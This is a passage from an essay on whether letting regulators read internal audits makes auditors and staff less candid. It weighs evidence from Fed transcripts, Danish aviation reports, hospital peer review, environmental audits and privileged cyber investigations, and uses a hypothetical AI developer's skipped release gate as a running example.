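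Conditions work less well when the fault was somebody's decision. The invented AI developer can fix its access system, but that doesn't settle what should happen to the head of research, who decided to skip the release gate. That decision was not obviously a crime or a falsification. A regulator that borrowed the FAA's five exclusions would need to decide in advance whether to add a sixth for people who knowingly bypass a safety rule. If it did, auditors would have a new reason to be vague about what people knew.

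### Secrecy from the people harmed

A use restriction can leave an injured person knowing less than the government does. One lawyer told the FAA that he or she had struggled to get records of the agency's approval of a large aircraft, and feared that Part 193 would make it harder for injured people to pursue their cases. The FAA replied that Part 193 would not cover those records because manufacturers submit them to comply with its rules. It added that the rule would not give the industry "any new means to hide information".

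Congress had made a related argument, that protecting voluntary information takes nothing from the public because the public doesn't have it now. This is persuasive if the information would otherwise not exist or would never leave the company. It is less persuasive once an agency uses confidential reports in place of public ones, as the NRC sometimes did. The NRC issued about 90 public notices a year on possible safety problems. GAO found that the NRC dropped about 12 planned notices over two years because INPO had already warned the industry confidentially. One concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. The plants' operators learned of the problem from INPO, but people living nearby may not have known that the NRC thought it could affect other plants too. GAO recommended that the NRC issue such notices regardless of what INPO had done.

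The Patient Safety Act answers the objection better, because it leaves original records unprotected and a patient can still use them to prove what happened. But the protected analysis may be the only proof of what the hospital knew and when. In such cases secrecy can defeat the patient's claim, and defenders of the law have to argue that franker reporting saves enough patients to justify that loss. That may well be true for drug errors, which many hospitals make and can learn from together, but it seems less likely for a fault found at only one company.

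### Capture of the regulator

A regulator that reads confidential reports may come to depend on the companies that supply them. The Critical Mass Energy Project alleged that the NRC had planned much stricter reporting rules until INPO offered to run a voluntary system instead. It warned that agencies and industry could "conspire" to keep information from the public by making submissions voluntary when the agencies could have compelled them. The D.C. Circuit replied that FOIA does not require agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible. This is a fair reading of the statute, but it doesn't rule out the danger.

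Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, argued in her dissent that the INPO reports, together with the NRC's response to them, would show the public how well the NRC was doing its job. If both stay secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether a regulator is acting discreetly or doing nothing.

Some evidence pointed to the second. Public Citizen, the group behind the Critical Mass project, compared 56 INPO reports and evaluations with the NRC's own assessments of the same plants. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports that the group concluded the NRC had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas it evaluated. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because INPO holds plants to a higher standard than the law does, so the NRC may have had no violation to pursue. Public Citizen also had 56 of the documents, which suggests they were not kept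 very secret.

The NRC had relied on INPO to some extent. It carried out ten special inspections of plants' management controls in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. The NRC may have lost little by cutting them. Its staff thought INPO's evaluations were more comprehensive, and one of the NRC's own special inspections, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1984, did not prevent a serious series of equipment failures there. By 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

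GAO could reach that conclusion because its staff examined the INPO documents in the NRC's files and interviewed officials on both sides. A legislature that restricts the use of internal audits could give a similar body a standing right to read them alongside the regulator's response and to publish whether the regulator had acted on serious findings. Companies would have one more reader to worry about, but that body would judge the regulator and could not punish the companies.

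## Evidence on whether outside readers reduce candor

Courts and regulators have mostly taken positions on the chilling effect without evidence. The D.C. Circuit treated it as common sense in the nuclear case, while the Supreme Court called it speculative in the tenure case.

No study appears to compare internal audit reports written for a regulator with similar reports that no regulator would see. Researchers have instead studied auditors who report to different people inside a company, central bankers who learned that the public would read their discussions, aviation staff who report incidents, hospitals that discipline doctors, and factories that check their own pollution. Much of this work concerns documents that the public or a court might read, and people may fear those readers more than a regulator.

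### Why lost candor is hard to measure

Researchers can't see what auditors choose to leave out of their reports, so they tend to count what the reports include. That count can fall either because the company has fewer faults or because its auditors have become less candid. Suppose a company has 100 faults, and its auditors find 60% of them and write up 80% of what they find. Their reports contain 100 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 faults. Then a regulator starts reading the reports, and the next year's contain only 36. Management may have fixed a quarter of the faults before the audit because it knew an inspector would see the results (75 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 36). Or the auditors may now write up only 60% of what they find (100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36).

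A rising count is just as ambiguous. In Europe, reports of runway incursions, in which something is on a runway when it shouldn't be, rose from 55 in 1999 to 543 in 2004, according to FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol most concerned about lack of reporting culture in some member states*. Yet Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic control, said that the number of incursions posing a real risk was falling. One of its officials told FlightGlobal that for every incident a controller reports, probably more than ten go unreported. If that is right, reports could increase tenfold with no increase in incidents. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* similarly says that US hospitals' voluntary reports of serious harm reflect each hospital's reporting culture and can't be turned into rates.

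The number of findings also doesn't measure their quality. An audit team could report ten findings about mislabeled folders and leave out the head of research's decision to skip the release gate.

Reading the audit reports themselves would be better, but companies may not allow it. In 2002, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tried to check for a federal health agency whether hospitals and health plans were reporting disciplinary actions against doctors as the law required. They refused to open their records even after the firm offered them amnesty for any violations, and it gave up, according to Benson, Benson and Stein's *Hospital Quality Improvement* (2016). Researchers are outside readers too, and the organizations that give them access probably have the least to hide.

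### Auditors who report to the audit committee

One experiment comes fairly close to the question because its subjects were working internal auditors. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) had 172 experienced auditors assess the risk of fraud in a case. They varied the level of risk and whether the auditors reported to management or to the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's auditing.

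Auditors felt more personally threatened when they reported a high risk to the committee than when they reported it to management, and they rated risks lower when reporting to the committee. This is surprising because reporting to the committee is supposed to protect auditors from managers who don't want to hear bad news, which should make their ratings franker. At the invented AI developer, the skipped release gate might get a "high" rating in a report to managers and a "medium" in a report to the board.

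This is good evidence that who reads a report can change what auditors write, because the researchers controlled the facts of the case. The audit committee can't fine the company or prosecute anyone, so a regulator might well have a larger effect.

The implications for regulator access depend largely on why the auditors felt threatened. If they expected managers to punish them for reporting bad news to people above them, regulator access would cause the same problem, and a ban on retaliation might reduce it. But they may instead have expected directors to demand proof. An auditor who lowers a rating because the evidence is thin is being careful, and a board may be better off with the lower rating.

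The experiment has the usual weaknesses of its kind. Nobody's job was at stake, and the auditors only gave ratings, whereas a real report contains pages of findings that can be frank even when the heading is mild. The experiment also compared one reader with another, whereas regulator access adds a reader to management and the board.

Norman, Rose and Suh (2011) ran a related experiment with 73 chief audit executives and their deputies, who decided how much of an accounting error a company should correct. Their decisions depended significantly on whether the error was in the main financial figures or only in information disclosed alongside them. Senior auditors, too, seem to consider where an error will appear as well as how large it is.

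### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on how people talk when they expect outsiders to read their words comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The Federal Reserve had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help staff prepare minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, Chair Alan Greenspan revealed that the Fed had kept transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and then to publish future ones with a five-year delay.

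This gave researchers a rare full record of what people said when they thought no outsider would read it. They could compare it with what the same people said once they knew outsiders would. Greenspan had warned Congress that if members had to worry about publicity for half-formed ideas, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members voiced less dissent from the chair's proposals after 1993. They examined discussions as well as votes, which was sensible because members often disagree but seldom vote against the chair. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the rarity of dissenting votes largely to the chair's power, so some conformity would exist without any publicity.

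Their comparison of the years before and after 1993 can't show that publicity was the cause, because the economy changed and new members joined over the same period. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tried to deal with both problems. They followed the 19 members who were serving when Greenspan made the disclosure, and used software to sort what those members said from 1989 to 1997 into topics. They also separated the two parts of each meeting. Members first discussed the economy, mostly in prepared statements, and then debated what to do about interest rates.

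After 1993, members made about 16% fewer statements in the policy debate and asked 29% fewer questions, but they spoke 30% more words and used 45% more numbers. In the discussion of the economy, they used 53% more numbers and asked about as many questions as before. The debate had apparently become more like a series of speeches. Some of the change may be due to editing, because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections.

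Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with veterans, the same kind of comparison suggested earlier for device and drug audits. Newcomers have reputations to build, so publicity should affect them more than it affects veterans, while both groups face the same recession and the same editors. In the policy debate, the number of statements fell more for a newcomer than for a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, by an extra 34% of the average before 1993. The number of questions fell by an extra 52%. Newcomers also kept to a narrower range of topics. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost none of these effects, so newcomers were probably not already drifting in this direction.

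The evidence that publicity discouraged open disagreement is weaker than the evidence that it discouraged questions. Newcomers became more likely to go along with Greenspan's proposals, but only by 3.5%. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent in the same comparison, the effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The loss of questions may matter more than the loss of dissent, since a person can ask a question before being sure that anything is wrong.

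#### The gain in preparation

The same members also seem to have prepared more. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers' use of numbers rose by 48% relative to veterans', and newcomers raised a wider range of topics than before. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as the effect of accountability, in which people who know that outsiders will eventually judge their work collect more information before the meeting.

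To weigh the gain against the loss, the researchers measured a member's influence by how well the topics they raised predicted what colleagues discussed later in the same meeting and at the next one. By this measure, newcomers had more influence on their colleagues after 1993, including on Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit from preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity.

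That conclusion is less secure than the findings on numbers and questions. A newcomer who had learned to raise topics that already interested the chair would also seem influential, because the chair would probably still be discussing them at the next meeting. This explanation doesn't fit the discussion of the economy, where newcomers became less like their colleagues. It fits the policy debate better, where newcomers became somewhat more like their colleagues, and the researchers' strongest results on influence are from one policy debate to the next. The measure also can't detect whether a member raised the right topic but withheld their concerns. Transcripts don't show whether members moved their frank conversations to the telephone.

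#### What carries over to audits

An audit report resembles the prepared statements more than the debate, because auditors write it in advance, revise it and attach evidence. Staff interviews, and the meetings where auditors and managers argue about a rating, are more like the debate. If people in companies react as the committee did, regulator access would lead to reports with more figures and better support, but the conversations behind them would be more guarded. The early remark from Johnson & Johnson's lawyer about taking more care with the wording of device audits is consistent with this but hardly proves it.

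Outside readers may affect candor more in internal audits than they did at the Fed. An inspector could read an audit report within months and punish the company, whereas the Fed's transcripts came out five years later and their readers could only think less of the speakers. But inspectors usually keep reports confidential, while the Fed's transcripts were public and named each speaker, so an employee whose name stays in the regulator's file may feel safer than a central banker did.

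### Reports from Danish pilots and controllers

Denmark's aviation authority was already reading incident reports when, in 1997, the country's freedom of information law forced it to disclose their contents to the public. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to slides by Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007). Airlines criticized the authority, and the accident investigation board stopped giving it additional information.

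Parliament responded in 2001 by unanimously changing the law. Under the new system, reporting is compulsory, but those who report are immune from penalties, and breaking the promise of secrecy is an offense (SKYbrary, *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*). In a paper published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, Denmark told the agency that two years of experience showed "a clear improvement in reporting."

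The fall in 1998 is more informative than the recovery. In 1996, pilots and controllers were already reporting to the regulator, which could read everything they sent. The new readers were journalists and the public. The number of reports then fell by half within about a year, and safer flying is unlikely to explain a drop that large. This suggests that people tolerate a regulator as a reader much better than they tolerate publicity, and it supports laws like the FAA's Part 193 that keep safety information from the public while letting the agency read it.

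The recovery in reporting can't be attributed to any one provision of the 2001 law, which introduced secrecy, immunity and a duty to report together. The duty to report could raise the number of reports on its own.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the fall in reports. The authority compared only two years, and the slides don't show whether the missing reports were about near collisions or broken radios. The authority also had an interest in showing that disclosure was harmful, since it had faced criticism over disclosure and had begun discussing a new reporting system with the transport ministry in 1998.

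Other confidential reporting systems seem to have had similar trouble. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, note that reporting has fallen sharply or stopped when contributors risked being exposed, for example through court proceedings. They add that confidential reports are typically more candid than other kinds, which is one of the few claims in this research about what reports contain rather than how many there are. They rely on earlier work for both points.

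The Danish result probably overstates how many findings auditors would withhold. A pilot who reports a mistake is usually volunteering information about their own conduct and can avoid trouble by staying silent. An auditor's job is to report other people's mistakes, and the board will notice if the annual report doesn't arrive.

It may be a fairer guide to the people auditors interview. The two engineers at the invented AI developer could have kept quiet about the head of research as easily as a pilot can keep quiet about a wrong turn on a taxiway. The auditors would still have found the missing sign-off in the access logs and reported it candidly, but they wouldn't have known that anyone had skipped the gate deliberately.

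### Hospitals with more and less protection

If fear of outsiders makes people less candid, legal protection should make them more candid. Researchers can test this in US hospitals because states protect peer review to different degrees. A state may give reviewers immunity from lawsuits by the doctors they discipline, a privilege that keeps their records out of court, confidentiality rules that apply outside court, or some combination.

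Scheutzow (1999), in *State Medical Peer Review*, used reports to the National Practitioner Data Bank to test whether this protection led to more discipline. Federal law requires hospitals to tell the Data Bank when they restrict a doctor's right to practice at the hospital for more than 30 days because of incompetence or misconduct. Scheutzow classified the states' laws, and researchers at the University of Washington compared reporting over five years, adjusting for differences between hospitals.

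The hospitals had reported 3,328 disciplinary actions. According to Benson and colleagues, states with stronger immunity and privilege had fewer reports, and confidentiality laws made no difference. Penalties for failing to report, however, seemed to increase reporting. According to Public Citizen, hospitals in three states with strong penalties were 40% more likely to have reported at least one action than hospitals in states with none. For 100 typical city hospitals, that meant about 11 extra reports over five years.

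These results are awkward for defenders of the privilege, but they don't show that protection makes doctors less candid. Scheutzow had to assume that better peer review leads to more discipline, and acknowledged in a note that the best committees may catch problems early enough to make discipline unnecessary. A committee could discuss a surgeon's technique frankly, send the surgeon for training and report nothing.

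The findings on privilege and penalties are also hard to separate. Scheutzow classed only three states as having no privilege (New Jersey, Oklahoma and West Virginia) and only three as having strong penalties (California, New Jersey and West Virginia). New Jersey and West Virginia are on both lists, so if hospitals there reported more because of the fines, the lack of a privilege could look beneficial. Legislatures may also have passed stronger protection where doctors were already reluctant to discipline each other.

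Federal law gave reviewers some immunity in every state, so Scheutzow was comparing states with more protection to states with less. Benson and colleagues argue that secrecy was high in every state, which would explain why confidentiality laws had no visible effect. They use the results to support abolishing all legal protection for peer review. That goes well beyond the evidence, because no state in the study had done this.

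The finding on penalties is some evidence that companies, too, would record more known faults if the penalties for omitting them were severe enough. But a hospital's failure to report a surgeon's three-month suspension is much easier to discover than an auditor's failure to record a suspicion, because the suspension creates paperwork and angers the surgeon.

#### Staying below the threshold

Hospitals could also avoid creating anything they would have to report. In a federally funded study of 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest, described by Public Citizen, a fifth said that since the Data Bank opened they had relied more on measures that didn't trigger a report. Thirteen percent had increased their monitoring of doctors, and 12% had required more education instead of restricting doctors' practice. Seven percent had let doctors resign or give up their privileges, and 5% had imposed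 suspensions shorter than 31 days.

Some of these changes may have been good for patients. Closer monitoring of a struggling doctor is reasonable, and hospitals may have had other reasons for it. But a 30-day suspension is hard to explain except by the 31-day rule. The figures rely on what hospitals admitted to researchers, so the true numbers could be higher.

An internal audit team could do something similar if a regulator asked to see only its "high" findings, or only its final reports. The skipped release gate could become a "medium", or an "observation" in a separate memo to the head of infrastructure. The memo might be entirely frank, but the regulator wouldn't see it. A regulator that wants to avoid this has to choose carefully which findings and reports it reads, because people will notice which ones it doesn't.

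### Factories and their pollution audits

The largest survey on whether companies conduct fewer audits when outsiders might read them came from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) in 1998. More than 20 states had by then passed laws that kept environmental audits from regulators or courts, or waived penalties for violations that a company found and disclosed. Other states had adopted milder policies, and others had done neither. Interviewers questioned environmental managers at 988 manufacturing plants. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, give the results:

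| Plants in states with | Audited four years earlier | Audited at time of survey | Change | Auditing plants that had ever disclosed a violation they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An audit law | 74% | 78% | +4 points | 28% |
| An audit policy | 76% | 82% | +6 points | 29% |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | +7 points | 29% |

Auditing grew slightly less in states with audit laws than in states with no such measure, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Among managers who knew their state had an audit law, 62% said it had no impact on their audit program, and 27% said the impact was minor.

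Managers said they had other reasons to audit. Ninety percent called it very important to measure their compliance and to find violations before inspectors did. The survey lends some support to the Ninth Circuit's similar assumption about the cruise line's safety reviews. Stoner and Miller also describe a 1996 campaign in which the EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offered reduced penalties for violations they disclosed, and told them that inspections would begin the next year. Twelve disclosed violations. There was no comparison group of mills that got no letter, so it's impossible to say how many would have disclosed violations anyway, but the result doesn't suggest that the prospect of inspection deters companies from looking for violations.

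Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which opposed the audit laws and paid for the survey but didn't design or run it. Their conclusion that the advertised benefits of the laws "simply do not exist" is too strong. If the three groups were about equal in size, comparisons between them had a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, so the laws could have raised auditing a little without the difference showing in the results. Only 41% of the plants that the NCSL approached took part, and those that did no auditing were perhaps the least eager to talk about it.

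The more serious problem is that even plants in states without a law had little to fear. The EPA had long refrained from routinely asking for audit reports, and Stoner and Miller say it had seldom used them in enforcement. The NCSL was therefore mostly comparing two groups of companies whose reports regulators rarely read. A state law also couldn't fully reassure a company worried about the EPA, which enforces federal law.

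Still, among plants that did not audit, 47% in states with an audit law and 36% in states with a policy cited concern that regulators might obtain a report and use it against them. Since only about a fifth of plants did no auditing, these were roughly 6% to 10% of all plants in those states. That range is a rough upper limit on the share of responding plants that avoided auditing because of outside readers. Many plants that cited this concern probably had other reasons too, and the most common was that they had few problems complying.

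The survey did not cover what the auditors wrote, so a plant that audited every year and recorded only trivial faults counted the same as one that audited as often and recorded every fault.

### Which kinds of chilling the evidence supports

The best-supported finding is that people say less when the public or a court may learn what they said. After sudden changes in who could read the record, Danish aviation staff filed half as many reports and Fed members asked far fewer questions. Neither group was writing audits. The people most likely to react this way to the release of an audit are the employees whom auditors interview, especially junior ones.

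The evidence for softer ratings is moderate. It comes mainly from one experiment with real auditors and an imaginary case, and the Fed results on open disagreement add only a little. Some evidence also suggests that companies reclassify problems to keep them out of an outsider's view, since a fifth of the rural hospitals reported making more use of measures that had this effect.

There is little evidence that companies stop auditing when regulators can see the reports. Most of the surveyed plants audited themselves whether or not a law protected them, and device makers and many banks are required to audit. Nobody seems to have tested whether auditors narrow the scope of their audits, which would be harder to notice than stopping them and could matter more.

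There is little evidence on how candor changes when a regulator reads reports but keeps them confidential. The Danish authority was already reading reports in 1996, when it received twice as many as it did after the disclosure, so access by a regulator alone evidently doesn't silence everyone. But no study shows how many more reports there would have been if it had never read them. In the earlier example of 40 faults, the outcome depended on whether auditors would withhold more than a fifth of what they found. A loss on the Danish scale would exceed that, but it followed disclosure to the public. For access by a regulator alone, the research so far is compatible with a loss of a few percent or of a quarter. The gain in preparation at the Fed suggests that the faults auditors do record may come with better evidence.

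## Audits run through lawyers

A company whose auditors become more guarded may still want a frank account of what went wrong, and it can ask a lawyer to commission one. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. Work product protection covers material that people prepare because they expect litigation. Judges who reject a self-critical analysis privilege routinely apply both. If companies respond to regulator access by moving their candid writing into lawyers' files, inspectors will see only the blander documents and gain very little from access.

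### Setting up a privileged audit

Lawyers have refined the method mostly while investigating cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes the usual steps and reports that outside lawyers directed 49% of the security firm CrowdStrike's investigations in 2020.

Suppose the invented AI developer's general counsel, its most senior in-house lawyer, hears a rumor about the fifth model before the auditors open the access logs. The general counsel hires an outside law firm under a contract to advise on the company's legal exposure, with no mention of improving the release gate. The law firm hires technical specialists to read the logs. It chooses people who have never worked for the company, so that nobody can call the work a continuation of ordinary consulting, and the legal department pays them. Lawyers edit the specialists' drafts and join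 their calls with staff. The final report goes to a few executives and perhaps the board.

The engineers who fix the access system still need instructions, so the company keeps a separate, plain record that from a certain date the system refuses any model with no sign-off on file. The record doesn't mention the head of research. An inspector may read it and learn about as much as from the changed mixing time at the drug factory.

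The retailer Target ran two separate investigations after hackers broke into its systems in 2013. The payment card industry required one, and Target accepted that plaintiffs could see the results. Lawyers supervised the other, and a court allowed Target to withhold its findings. But nearly all the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed denied that companies commonly run two investigations to protect privilege. Companies usually run a single investigation, which the lawyers control.

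### Which audits the courts protect

In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the leading case on attorney-client privilege for companies, the Supreme Court wrote that the privilege exists to encourage "full and frank communication" between lawyers and their clients. The Court also wanted to protect lawyers' efforts to keep companies within the law, which is close to what auditors do. Applying the privilege is difficult because an investigation usually has business purposes as well as legal ones.

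In 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three nearby states, took a generous view of legal privilege for internal investigations. The energy company FirstEnergy had commissioned two such investigations after federal prosecutors implicated it in a bribery scheme. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* (2025) recounts that stockholders sued and asked for everything the investigations had produced. The trial judge ordered FirstEnergy to hand it over. According to Goldstein and Kutcher's *6th Circuit FirstEnergy Ruling Protects Key Legal Privileges* (2025), the judge thought the company had investigated for business reasons, such as satisfying its auditor and deciding which executives to fire.

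The Sixth Circuit reversed the order. Attorney-client privilege depends on whether a company seeks legal advice, "not what it later does with that advice", as quoted in Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Restores Privilege Protections in In re FirstEnergy Corp. Mandamus Decision*. The AI developer's board could therefore dismiss the head of research based on the law firm's report and probably still keep the report from plaintiffs.

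In 2019 hackers stole personal data on 100 million Capital One customers. The day after discovering the theft, the bank hired a law firm, and together they hired the security company Mandiant, which wrote a report on how the bank's defenses had failed and what to fix. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing, because the bank couldn't show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The bank also had Mandiant on retainer before the breach and had passed the report to technical staff and managers.

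This matters for safety because the people who run the controls most need to read a report on their failure, and Capital One's decision to show them its report counted against the bank. A cautious lawyer will take this into account even in the Sixth Circuit.

Routine audits get much less protection than investigations. After a breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014. The court called them "normal business functions performed on a regular basis" and held that putting lawyers in charge didn't make them privileged. A device maker's yearly internal audit looks much like Premera's, so the company probably can't keep it from FDA just by having the general counsel supervise it.

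The restaurant chain Arby's hired a consultant solely to help its lawyer judge whether it complied with a payment card security standard, and a court protected their communications even though they predated any breach. If a law required AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, a developer could ask its lawyers whether it had complied and call the resulting audit legal advice. Schwarcz and colleagues think that a legal requirement to do the work isn't enough to protect it. Still, the more of a company's safety practice the law covers, the easier it is to describe an audit as a legal question.

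Attorney-client privilege, like the protection for hospital peer review, doesn't cover underlying facts such as those in the access logs. Opponents could also ask the two engineers what the head of research said to them, though not what they told the lawyers. But an inspector who hasn't read the report would first have to work out which two of some 300 engineers to ask.

### Showing the report to a regulator

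If the developer shows its lawyers' report to a regulator, it risks waiver, the loss of a legal privilege through disclosure. Disclosure to any outsider can end attorney-client privilege, but work product protection may survive unless the outsider is an adversary. An evaluator such as METR probably isn't an adversary, but a regulator that can fine the company may well be.

Companies have asked courts to allow selective waiver, which would let them show a privileged document to a regulator and still withhold it from everyone else. Courts are divided, but most refuse. The privilege exists so that clients will talk freely to their lawyers, and a client willing to show the conversation to the government doesn't seem to have needed secrecy to talk freely. It also seems unfair to let a company choose which of its opponents may read a document.

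But if showing a report to the regulator waives privilege, a company that fears plaintiffs far more than the regulator will show it to neither. Congress has accepted this argument for banks and for operators of critical infrastructure. A 2022 law requires those operators to report certain cyber incidents to the government, but reporting doesn't waive privilege. The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, has proposed a selective waiver statute for cybersecurity information generally, according to JD Supra's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info*.

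Without such a statute, lawyers tend to describe their findings to regulators instead of handing them over. FirstEnergy told the government its conclusions but not the substance of its lawyers' advice, and the Sixth Circuit found that this didn't waive privilege. The company had also given thousands of documents from the investigations to its outside auditor. According to Crowell & Moring's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations*, this didn't waive the privilege either, partly because the auditor's records confirmed that FirstEnergy had asserted it.

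A regulator's access to audit reports seems to depend at least as much on its power as on the law of waiver. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that he always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission, because his clients had to deal with it on other matters. Many lawyers thought sharing reports with the Federal Trade Commission was not worth the risk. A state insurance regulator usually got the reports it requested, since it could threaten to revoke a company's license. Another regulator rarely obtained reports but often didn't need them to establish a violation, which lends some support to FDA's old view that inspectors can manage with other records.

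### Investigations that end without a report

Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how hackers got in. All 23 lawyers said they didn't always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

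Companies with good security were more likely to get a written report than companies with terrible security, which had the most to learn from one. This makes sense from a lawyer's point of view, because a report on a company with good security does little harm in court.

When investigators did write reports, lawyers edited them heavily. One lawyer told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a report to state that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers were especially keen to keep recommendations out, because if investigators recommend nine changes and the company makes three, the other six will look very bad after the next attack.

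Many lawyers thought it was enough to brief the company orally, but most investigators and some lawyers disagreed. When employees leave, their successors have no written report to consult. Technical staff who want money for better security can't show their managers that outside experts recommended it. One investigator pointed out that it isn't practical to read out 7,000 internet addresses for a company to block. The employees who knew the systems best often had to leave a call after answering the lawyers' questions, so they never heard the investigators' conclusions.

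The researchers acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common these practices are across the industry. But they interviewed lawyers at 70% of the firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers, so the practices are not limited to a few unusual lawyers. Some interviewees also had a commercial interest in their answers. Investigators can use recommendations to sell further services, and lawyers who stress the importance of privilege keep control of the investigation.

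The study's findings are more troubling for investigations than for routine audits. Most interviewees thought that companies would keep checking their security before any attack, even though plaintiffs could usually obtain the results, because the benefit of preventing a breach far outweighed the risk in court. But some lawyers toned down these assessments too. One received an assessment full of red warnings and told the specialists to leave it in draft. As with the environmental audits, companies keep checking, but what they write down may be less candid.

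The lawyers mainly attributed their caution to plaintiffs and the *Capital One* decision. One said he used to have written reports in about 75% of cases and now has none in at least 75%. The study therefore shows what happens to an inquiry once lawyers run it, but not that regulators drove companies to their lawyers. Device makers would be a better test of whether regulators have that effect. If FDA's new access moves candid writing into privileged files, device makers' law firms should be hiring more quality specialists than they did before February 2026.

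### Meta's research on young users

Meta's dispute with the District of Columbia concerns research rather than audits, but it gives an unusual view of what lawyers advise when employees study their company's possible harms. The District sued Meta in 2023 over its treatment of young users. During discovery, Meta handed over four documents, then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023 and show Meta researchers passing on or discussing lawyers' advice about their work.

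According to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), two of the documents relayed advice to remove findings showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those findings. Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth recounted legal advice on a presentation about harmful content that researchers planned to give to executives. This last document is perhaps the most worrying for candor, because the presentation was meant for people inside the company.

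Judge Yvonne Williams assumed that the documents were privileged but ordered Meta to produce them under the crime-fraud exception. The exception removes the privilege from legal advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud, and in the District of Columbia it also covers some other serious misconduct. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", as Engadget reported in *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

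In January 2026 two California courts considered the same documents and refused to apply the exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, describes both rulings. A federal judge read employees' sworn statements, which Williams had declined to consider, and noted that the versions from before and after the advice still exist. A state judge in Los Angeles held that lawyers may advise a company on where to direct its future research, how to characterize the findings and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

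The two business groups argue that lawyers do this kind of thing every day, such as warning employees not to write "this is negligence" in their notes or querying drafts that present one person's guess as the company's conclusion. If such advice counts as obscuring liability, almost any advice on reducing legal risk would lose its protection. The criticism is fair, because Williams's reasoning leaves it unclear where ordinary caution ends and obscuring liability begins.

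The California approach is clearer, but it only tests for lost evidence. It works for a finding that somebody deleted from a draft, since the earlier draft either exists or doesn't. It can't detect a study that lawyers talked researchers out of, or a conclusion that a researcher learned not to write. A company could comply fully while its researchers became much less candid.

In July 2026, the District's highest court declined to overturn Williams's order. It would have stepped in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud, as quoted in MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). Its refusal was therefore not quite an endorsement of the order. In August, Meta settled with the District and most of the states for about $17 billion, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves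 $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026), so the District's case is unlikely to establish what Meta did with the advice.

Disputes over Meta's use of privilege continued in the remaining litigation. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that a federal judge ordered the company to reconsider its claims over 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The hats suggest that employees had noticed the habit of claiming privilege, but they prove nothing about any particular document.

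### What one email can do

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, explains in *The 6D effect* that a plaintiff often has to show that a company knew about a danger, and that a written warning from an employee is very good proof. He concludes that a single email can make a company much more careful, because ignoring the danger has become more expensive. But companies know this, so they teach employees to avoid writing about risk.

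Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault causes an accident and a $50 million lawsuit. Without a written warning, the plaintiffs would win 20% of the time, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 0.2 × $50 million = $1 million. A $2 million repair isn't worth it to the company. Then an engineer sends an email warning about the fault, and the plaintiffs' chance of winning rises to 60%. The expected cost is now 0.1 × 0.6 × $50 million = $3 million, so the company makes the repair.

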